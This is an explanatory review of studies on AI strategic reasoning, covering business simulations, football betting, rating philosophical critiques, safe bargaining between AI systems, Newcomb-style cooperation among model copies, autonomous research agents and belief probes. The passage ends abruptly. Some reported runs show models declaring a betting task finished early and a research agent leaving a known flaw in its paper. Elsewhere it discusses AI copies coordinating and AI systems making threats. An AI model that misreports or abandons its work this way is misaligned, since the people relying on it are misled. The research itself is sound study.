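In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery company for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget between the two technologies.

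Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the older battery, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors can then take over, but only after several years of investment in features customers want. A player who ignores them can make good profits and still end with a shrinking company. One who moves too early reduces the older business's profits, which pay for the research. The best results usually come from making the older battery cheaper to produce while investing modestly in the new technology from early on. In the standard mode, the player is fired after three loss-making years in a row or for missing sales forecasts by too much.

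The simulation represents competition through news events and falling prices, so no rival responds to what the player does. It therefore tests planning under uncertainty more than strategic reasoning in the strict sense.

Players get no instruction on what to maximize, so Allen and McDonald scored each run on the average of three results: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. They first rescaled each result so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. For comparison, they used the first complete attempts of 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university, from five years between 2018 and 2025.

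Of the 34 models, GPT-3.5 and the others from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below it. These models tended to make good profits but earned little from supercapacitors. In one run, GPT-5 paused all supercapacitor research because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

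The student average is a rough standard. The students did the exercise at home in an hour or two, during an innovation course that covered the problem the simulation poses. Some later students may have used AI despite instructions not to. Beating a student average also does not show that a model can match an experienced executive.

### What could explain the decline

Allen and McDonald describe a decline from the models of early 2025 to those of late 2025. But time alone doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. The versions of o3 and o4-mini they ran both have the date 16 April 2025 in their names, yet one scored near the top and the other scored below the students.

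The disguise is unlikely to have caused the decline. The researchers renamed the company EnergyCo and the supercapacitor the Quantum Storage Cell, and rewrote the background text, to keep models from recalling published advice. When they asked six models how to win at Back Bay Battery, four gave accurate descriptions, but none said anything useful about EnergyCo. A model might still recognize the case from the full briefing, but that should have raised its score. The disguise could explain the decline only if it hurt strong models more than weak ones, and Świechowski and colleagues found the opposite when they renamed the terms in game rules. The researchers' extra runs varied the prompt and the firing rule but kept the disguise, so they don't show whether it caused the decline.

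The scoring matters more. Two of the three parts of the score reward sales, and those two parts were correlated at 0.76 in the models' runs. Profit and final supercapacitor revenue were correlated at only 0.20. A model that takes profit to be the goal, as many managers would, can therefore achieve it and still score poorly.

Allen and McDonald tested whether the models had misunderstood the goal by telling them to maximize revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still scored lower than the lighter models had with the vague prompt, so a misunderstood goal does not fully explain their results. The lighter models did much worse with the new prompt because they spent too heavily on the new technology and lost their jobs early. Average scores were lower, but they now rose with release date. If one added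 sentence can reverse the trend, the original trend reflects how models interpret a vague request as well as how good they are at strategy.

The threat of being fired also affected the ranking. Without it, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, came first and o3-mini fell noticeably. In the standard mode, o3-mini had the best score, partly because its careful pricing kept it from being fired. But even o3-mini often neglected the new technology. In many of those runs it invested very little in supercapacitors, though it still finished with about $50 million in revenue from them.

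GPT-5 and o3 still favoured profit over the new technology when they could not be fired. There is therefore better evidence that some strong models of 2025 leaned too far toward the core business than that strategic ability declined. Allen and McDonald have published their code and maintain a results page, *BBB Benchmark*, but no other team seems to have published a replication. How the leading models of 2026 would score is also unknown.

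### How much to bet

A business simulation can reward several goals at once, but a bettor who wants to end up as rich as possible has only one. The difficulty is that even a bettor with good predictions can go broke by staking too much. In 1956, John Kelly worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets. If a bet wins with probability p and pays r pounds of profit for each pound staked, the best share of one's money to stake is

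f = [r × p − (1 − p)] / r

Suppose a bet pays even odds, so r = 1, and wins 55 percent of the time. The formula gives a stake of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10 percent of the bettor's current money. A win then multiplies the total by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. The table shows what £100 becomes after 100 such bets, with 55 wins and 45 losses in any order.

| Share staked each time | Average growth per bet | £100 becomes |
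|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | £146 |
| 10% | 0.50% | £165 |
| 20% | −0.01% | £99 |
| 30% | −1.6% | £20 |

Doubling the right stake to 20 percent removes all of the growth, even though every bet is still in the bettor's favour, because a 20 percent loss takes a 25 percent gain to repair. A bettor who wrongly believes that the chance of winning is 60 percent will calculate this doubled stake, so an error of five percentage points eliminates the growth. Many professionals therefore stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends. As the table shows, half the recommended stake keeps about three quarters of the growth.

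Bookmakers also build a margin into their odds. With a margin of 5.3 percent, a bet with an even chance of winning pays about 90 pence profit per pound staked instead of £1. The bettor who wins 55 percent of the time should then stake only about 5 percent of their bankroll, and its growth rate falls by more than three quarters.

### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, a model saw the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, which included a 5.3 percent margin. It could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It also had match results back to 1993, detailed player statistics, and a computer for writing and running prediction programs. After each matchday, it received the new results. A season took between 500 and 1,000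 tool calls, and a single GPT-5.4 run cost about $2,000.

The odds are historical and don't respond to the model's bets, so this isn't a contest against a thinking opponent either. But no set method guarantees a profit. The odds already reflect most of what is publicly known, so a model has to find information they don't reflect.

Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered the first version of the study, which tested eight models. The later version gives main results for five of them, each run five times. It leaves out Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Arcee Trinity because they could not reliably complete a season. Trinity placed no bets in two of its three runs. The table compares the five models with two people and with Dixon-Coles, a well-known statistical model from 1997.

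| Bettor | Average return (%) | Best run (%) | Worst run (%) | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting analyst | +5.1 | one run | one run | 39 |
| AI researcher | −4.3 | one run | one run | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9 | +34.1 | −32.9 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2 | +21.5 | −44.7 | 202 |
| Dixon-Coles | −15.4 | one run | one run | 249 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6 | −14.3 | −100 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0 | +33.7 | −100 | 360 |
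| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6 | −77.7 | −100 | 178 |

All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny. A model that bet a penny each time could have lost at most £1.20, or about half a percent of its £220 starting fund. Every model lost more than that on average. One GPT-5.4 run eventually concluded that it had no advantage over the market and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.

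The human comparison is much weaker than it looks in the table. The analyst, who had two years of experience with football models and a week to prepare, placed 39 bets in one season and made a profit of 5.1 percent. By the analyst's own probabilities, such a strategy would lose money 38 percent of the time. The AI researcher, who had no background in betting, lost money. The analyst's profit comes from one person in one season and could easily be luck, as could GPT-5.4's best run of 34.1 percent.

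The quality of the predictions is better evidence. In the simplest form of Kelly's theory, a bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. On the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the odds. More careful staking would have slowed their losses but probably not produced a profit.

In many of the 25 runs, the model didn't size its bets carefully. In seven, it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it when placing bets. Models' strategic failures often involve knowing a rule but not applying it. One Kimi K2.5 run ended when the model accidentally staked 98 percent of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In eight runs, the model declared the task finished before the season ended.

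In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for handling newly promoted teams, for which the past data offered no ready answer. Luton, for example, had played no Premier League matches in the period the data covered. In one run, GLM-5 noticed this on the first matchday and decided never to bet on Luton's games, but it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly recognized that its apparent advantage on a promoted team was implausible, then followed its prediction program anyway.

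Runs in which the model kept updating its approach lost 11.1 percent on average, compared with 70.0 percent for those that never did. This doesn't prove that updating helped, because several of the adaptive runs came from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were the strongest models anyway.

Contamination can't explain the losses, because a model that used its memory of the results should have done better. The season had ended before the models' training did, and in one run GPT-5.4 correctly recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, then set the memory aside. Grady and colleagues had told the models to follow a rule-based strategy or face a ban.

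The researchers also built a 52-point checklist from professional bettors' views on what a good strategy should contain. Opus 4.6 had the highest average among the models, 26.5 percent, while the human analyst's strategy scored 73.1 percent. The analyst shares a profession with the bettors consulted, which probably raised its score. Still, the checklist covers practical matters such as how to treat promoted teams and how to avoid being fooled by chance patterns in old results.

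Opus 4.6 did no better when it received more than 30 research papers on sports prediction, or when it ran in Anthropic's own coding harness. When the researchers gave it the checklist itself, its strategy score rose to 55.0 percent and its average loss fell to 0.7 percent. That average covers only three runs, and betting pennies would have done about as well. But the model could carry out much of a good method once it was given one, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in finding the method.

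## How well do models reason about strategy when no answer can be checked?

A bad betting method eventually shows in the bettor's bank balance, but no outcome will ever settle which of several equilibria is fairest, or how a player should treat an opponent who thinks exactly as they do. Testers can still check how well a model judges arguments about such questions. Cooper and colleagues built their September 2025 dataset to do this.

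### Rating criticisms instead of conclusions

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. People who disagree about whether it is true often agree about whether a particular objection to it is good. One objection is that the theory fails when the amount of well-being is infinite. This is a reasonable reply to a general defense of utilitarianism, but nearly irrelevant to a defense limited to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask people and models to rate each criticism in the context of the text it responds to.

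The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people rated the critiques from 0 to 1 on seven scales. One of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but five, and the others rated between 25 and 211 each.

| Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the text would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
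| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the text that the critique refutes. For example, a critique scores 0.25 if it half refutes claims that half of the case depends on. Raters often disagreed about whether a critique attacked a central claim weakly or a minor claim strongly, so the researchers compare only the product.

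One text in the dataset is meant to show that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises, which many philosophers deny. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, this argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise, by calling all of her beliefs true, including her moral ones, implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters scored it between 0.95 and 1.

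Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. The model correctly wrote that the premise describes a belief, but then objected that the premise hides a moral claim, which it called a well-known fallacy. That objection is a standard reply to arguments of this type and is often right. The error closely resembles answering "one third each" to the altered rock-paper-scissors. Cooper and colleagues consider it typical of the models' failures, which involve reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

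### How the models ranked

The researchers compared models by checking whether each one ranked pairs of critiques of the same text in the same order as Cooper did. A wrong order counts as an error equal to the difference between Cooper's two scores, and a tie counts as half that. They averaged the errors over all pairs for a text, then over all texts. Confusing two mediocre critiques therefore adds much less error than ranking a mediocre critique above a good one. For example, if Cooper gives three critiques 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, a model that swaps the last two has an error of 0.1/3, or about 0.03, while one that swaps the first two has an error of 0.6/3, or 0.2.

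| Rater | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

The margins of error are about 0.02 either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. It is clear, though, that newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, and large models better than small ones. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because training a model to please its users or to avoid controversy could make it a worse critic. GPT-5's error was a little under half that of random scoring.

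Extra reasoning made little difference. Across ten pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a reasoning mode, the error was lower with reasoning in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one, and no difference exceeded the margin of error. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's error went from 0.090 to 0.086, for example, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. In the chess test described earlier, by contrast, more reasoning cut GPT-5's losses in scattered positions by nearly two thirds.

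This result shows only that the special reasoning mode developers train added little. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the versions without that mode also wrote out some reasoning. The researchers guess that the mode added little because training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. The ten pairs don't include GPT-5 or o3-pro, which are both reasoning models.

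### How far to trust the ratings

Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could do well on their dataset by recognizing the style of the critiques, without following the arguments. The critiques written by language models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess.

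The ratings are also partly subjective. One text claims that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. A critique of it compares someone born without legs with someone whose government had their legs removed at birth, and argues that it's odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and their scores depended largely on how compelling they found the comparison. In a trial with 52 critiques, the raters met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements and settled all but three of the large ones. Most of the large disagreements had come from different readings of the text or the critique.

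The human raters still agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with them. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a combined measure of all the scales, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The gap may be partly due to the human raters working on the same project, which probably made them agree more than unrelated philosophers would. The researchers conclude that the top models, as of August 2025, were getting close to expert performance. The dataset's published results include no models from 2026.

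### A bargain that leaves the demands alone

Working through a new idea about bargaining is harder than judging a paragraph of criticism. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems, studies safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds whatever strategies the parties started with.

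*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over whose values a powerful successor will have. Each submits a program to bargain on its behalf. A's program demands 50 percent of the influence. B's demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so the device goes off.

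Now suppose each side adds a clause to its program. Under this clause, if the other side has the same clause and their demands clash, both will try to take over by force, but without doomsday devices. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80. If, to use invented numbers, doomsday is worth 0 to each side and an ordinary struggle is worth 30, the clause raises each side's payoff from 0 to 30. If A had been willing to settle for 20 percent, the demands would have been compatible and the clause would not have applied. If only one side has the clause, it has no effect.

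This only requires the two sides to agree that one way of failing to reach a deal is worse than another. Unlike a compromise, such as splitting the difference at 65 percent, it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair, which they may be unable to do.

The harder question is whether each side would want to sign. If a clash would do less damage, B might demand 90 percent instead of 80, and A could end up worse off for having agreed. A therefore needs assurance that its agreement won't affect B's demand. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of that assurance. In the weaker version, B demands the same whether or not A signs. In the stronger version, that demand must also match what B would have demanded had it known in advance that A wouldn't sign. If B demands 60 percent whether or not A signs, but would have demanded only 50 had it known A wouldn't, it meets the weaker version but not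 the stronger. Researchers haven't settled whether the stronger version is necessary.

### What is known about models' grasp of it

DiGiovanni reports that, "anecdotally", the group has found current models "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning" about these arrangements, even with substantial context. He adds that models do help with some conceptual tasks, and that the number of such tasks may soon grow quickly. The agenda, dated April 2026, gives no model names, prompts or counts for this judgement. The impression has some value because it comes from specialists who use models for this work, but it doesn't establish how large the weakness is or whether models released since then share it.

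The group planned to replace the impression with tests. Some would check whether models can tell if a described arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement. Others would place a model in a high-stakes negotiation and check whether it made an irreversible commitment without first looking for a safer option. The group also wanted to catch models treating disputed questions in the theory as settled. DiGiovanni expected clear-cut failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, a milder prediction than "mostly poor" might suggest.

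A follow-up notice, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), announces a guide to running these tests and offers collaborators access to a private code repository. No scores seem to have been published by early October 2026. The agenda also describes a benchmark of research tasks, such as finding errors in unpublished claims about the theory. By default the group intends to keep the benchmark internal, partly because publishing it could speed up progress in general AI capabilities, so outsiders may never see the results.

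Researchers have published measurements for one kind of safe Pareto improvement, the surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

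This works only if the agent gives in equally often to both threats. If it would give in to the advertising threat 40 percent of the time, it must also give in 40 percent of the time when Alice threatens to burn money. An agent could easily make the mistake of always refusing the second threat because burnt money doesn't hurt Bob, and Alice would then go back to the advertising threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four methods on 101 scenarios. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea and told the model to adopt the surrogate goal. Another split the job into three requests. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten scenario. This method and further training on examples both worked far better than the prompt alone. Because the model doesn't see the original scenario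 in the last step, it can't dismiss the threat as harmless.

The experiment shows that explaining the idea in a prompt wasn't enough to get the right behaviour from the models tested. It is weaker evidence of how well a model understands why the arrangement works, because an agent can follow the three steps without that understanding. The further training also used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

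### Newcomb's problem

Whether an agent should accept a new bargaining arrangement can depend on its decision theory, meaning its general rule for choosing between actions. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, a very reliable predictor presents a player with a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both.

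Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Players who take only the closed box average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while players who take both average $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence of what the predictor did, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. It recommends taking both, because the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way.

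There is a right answer to what each theory recommends, but not to which theory is correct. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that many specialists have strong opinions about which theory handles the problem best without naming a measure for comparing them. It proposes using average payoff under an explicit causal model. A defender of taking both boxes can reply that the predictor rewards people for choosing badly.

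Oesterheld and others have published a dataset of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that later results from Anthropic agree with theirs. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Because this finding concerns models' attitudes rather than their accuracy, it would be evidence of better reasoning only if evidential decision theory were known to be correct. The trend might equally arise because more capable models have absorbed more of the writing that defends the theory.

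### Playing against someone who thinks alike

Two copies of the same language model playing a prisoner's dilemma face a situation similar to Newcomb's problem. If they nearly always choose alike, one copy's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. Each model made each decision ten times.

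How similar the other player must be before cooperation is the better choice depends on what they are assumed to do otherwise. Under the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and when only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other 0. Let x be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If they otherwise do the opposite, cooperating earns 3x on average and defecting earns x + 5(1 − x), so cooperation is better when x is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If they otherwise defect, cooperating still earns 3x but defecting always earns 1, so the threshold falls to about 33 percent. Most models in the study made the second assumption, and a few made the first. A strict causal theorist rejects both calculations and defects even when x is 100 percent.

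Kundu and colleagues propose a more general rule, in which a player considering a switch of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b. A strategy is stable if no switch away from it raises the player's expected payoff. At b = 0 this is the ordinary equilibrium, and at b = 1 both players end up with the best strategy they could share. With the payoffs above, mutual defection is stable up to b = 1/3, since switching to cooperation earns 3b against the current 1. Mutual cooperation is stable from b = 1/2, since switching to defection earns b + 5(1 − b) against the current 3. A model can't determine from the payoff table alone which value of b to use.

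When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. These six included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Both cooperating and defecting at 100 percent have serious defenders among philosophers.

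Some of the behaviour is hard to defend on any theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its decisions when the similarity score was 80 percent, then fell back to zero at higher scores. If 80 percent similarity is a reason to cooperate, 100 percent should be a stronger one. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated in some cases even when the prompt said the similarity score was unavailable. Some models also cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. A tester can therefore find faults in a model's reasoning by checking whether its answers are consistent, without first deciding who is right about Newcomb's problem.

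### Research with no set method

Scientific research often requires choosing what to do without an established method or a quick way to tell whether the choice was good. It isn't strategic reasoning in the strict sense, because the data don't respond to the researcher's plans. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The original authors then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would.

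One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 of model use and access to specialized processors. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and the other paper 1 (a strong rejection).

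The agents did all of the engineering without human help, except for a fault in the harness that the researchers had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the original authors had started with. They went wrong when those ideas failed early tests, which were often too small to be conclusive. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, found that none worked, and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

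Neither agent started again, although both had time to and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

More reasoning did help here. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, which the researchers didn't think were worth sending to the authors for review. Changing the model and harness helped less. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question in OpenAI's own harness, used real data where Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, so it had little left to test the best one properly. It also failed to make a new contribution.

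Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the results did not entirely match the team's expectations. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

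The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For the second paper, the agent's own reviewer pointed out that failing with six hand-designed measures doesn't show that nothing would work. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Opus 4.8 could find the central flaw in an argument when asked to review it, but didn't act on the finding when writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues caution that these reviewers may not be good judges of research, since a reviewer that rejected every draft would also have been right about both papers.

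## Why do models fail at strategic tasks?

Claude Opus 4.8 could find the central flaw in its own draft when reviewing it, but left the flaw in the paper. In some KellyBench runs, models wrote code for the Kelly formula and then ignored it when they placed bets. Both cases suggest that models can fail to act on what they have worked out. A final score doesn't show which step failed, so researchers have begun to test the steps of a decision separately.

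### The steps of a decision

A player in a strategic game observes the rules and the other players' moves, forms a belief about what those players hold or will do, uses that belief to evaluate the possible actions, and then acts. For example, a game might have the following payoffs to the player.

| Player's move | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

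Suppose the opponent has played A in six of the last eight rounds. A sensible player expects A about 75 percent of the time. Playing A then earns 0.75 × 3.7 + 0.25 × 9.1 = 5.05 points on average, and playing B earns 7.43, so B is the best response. A player who chooses A loses the same amount whether they misread the history, wrongly expected the opponent to change, made an arithmetic error, or reasoned correctly but wrote the wrong letter.

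The payoffs come from a prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), which looked for the step that fails inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-action games like this one, as well as a three-player poker game with 20 cards and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player has to hide that they don't know the secret word.

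### Reading a belief from inside a model

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Sobotka and colleagues recorded a hidden state, h, from the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They then used a linear probe, which calculates

scores = W × h + b

and turns the scores into probabilities, for example that the opponent will play A. The weights W and b come from games in which the researchers know the right answer. For the two-action games, they used 65 percent of 4,000 games to fit the weights, 15 percent to choose settings and 20 percent to test the result. The language model itself doesn't change. Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate an internal belief, and they also asked each model to state its belief in words.

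They compared the two on five hidden facts, including the opponent's habits in the two-action games and an opponent's card in poker. The internal beliefs were more accurate for four. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder method of reading the internal beliefs.

The comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of examples with correct answers, while the model had to answer immediately with no examples. The probe might also calculate the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the facts in the prompt. This formula predicted the opponent's habits nearly as well as the probe did, since that mostly requires counting moves. But only the probe did better than chance at finding the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the models must have done part of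 those calculations internally.

### From observation to belief

Belief accuracy fell when the models had to combine several inferences. In the easiest version, the prompt stated that the opponent was one of two types, such as one that plays A 28 percent of the time and one that plays it 63 percent of the time. The model only had to count moves and find the closer match. Probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. When each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65 percent. Accuracy stayed low, and in some cases was close to chance, when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to work out two equilibria before comparing them with the moves.

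These versions differ in more than the number of inferences, so other differences may explain some or all of the decline. A poor belief didn't always lead to a poor move. In a rerun that stated the payoffs in every version, Llama's belief about the opponent's type was least accurate in the hardest version, but it still chose the best response to the true type 94 percent of the time there. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without identifying the type.

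The models also updated their beliefs less and less as a game went on. With the two types above, a move of A in any round should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the correct updates and the models' own. For internal beliefs, it fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action games and by the third turn of the other two games. In the two-action games, Llama's early updates were about the right size and its later ones were too small. This may do little harm against an opponent whose type never changes, because the early rounds have already given most of the evidence. It would do more harm against one who changes strategy midway, but the experiment didn't include such opponents.

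GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from March 2026, also became less accurate as the number of inferences grew. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, did better with two inferences than with one. Their updates also got worse over time, though more slowly.

### From belief to action

For the two-action games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by always choosing the best response to its internal belief. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's habits scores 100, Llama's actual play scored 34.4, while following its internal belief would have scored about 97. The same pattern held for the beliefs the models stated in words, so the result doesn't depend on the probe.

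The researchers also report that acting on its internal belief would have given the model a higher payoff in about 95 percent of games. That figure exaggerates the problem because it counts a game even if the model gave the worse action only a small probability. Llama's score of 34.4 is better evidence of a serious failure.

Part of the failure came from a bias toward the letter A, which has nothing to do with strategy. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first.

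To test whether the internal beliefs influence actions, the researchers shifted the hidden state toward a chosen belief by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to it. In about 70 percent of trials in the two-action games, this moved the models' choices toward the ones they make when the belief is true, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With gpt-oss in poker, it worked no better than chance. The models may use their beliefs poorly, or the probe may capture only part of what guides their actions, as Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently earn them more points.

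GPT-5.4 mini nearly closed this gap in games with two actions, where following its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5 percent of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1 percent. The study doesn't report the same comparison for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but writing out their reasoning mostly removed their preference for particular letters.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested smaller models at every decision in five games, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B each chose an action and then, in a separate request, stated a belief about what the opponent was hiding. On average, their beliefs were further from the correct ones than if they had never updated. Their actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent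 for random actions. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent examined where equilibrium play varies with what the player sees, the model's action never did.

The wording of the requests may explain part of this mismatch. The request for a belief described an opponent who can't be exploited, while the request for an action didn't describe the opponent. The fixed actions also depended partly on a setting that makes a model always give its most likely answer. With slightly more randomness, far fewer combinations produced fixed actions, but the results on beliefs held.

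There is some evidence that beliefs guide a model's actions when it reasons in writing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that, in most of the games it studied, the model chose better actions when it correctly identified its opponent. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, the model ended almost half of the rounds with a wrong belief about its opponent, but it learned to cooperate when its belief was correct. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the mistakes in those games began with wrong beliefs about the opponent.

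### When models do follow a belief

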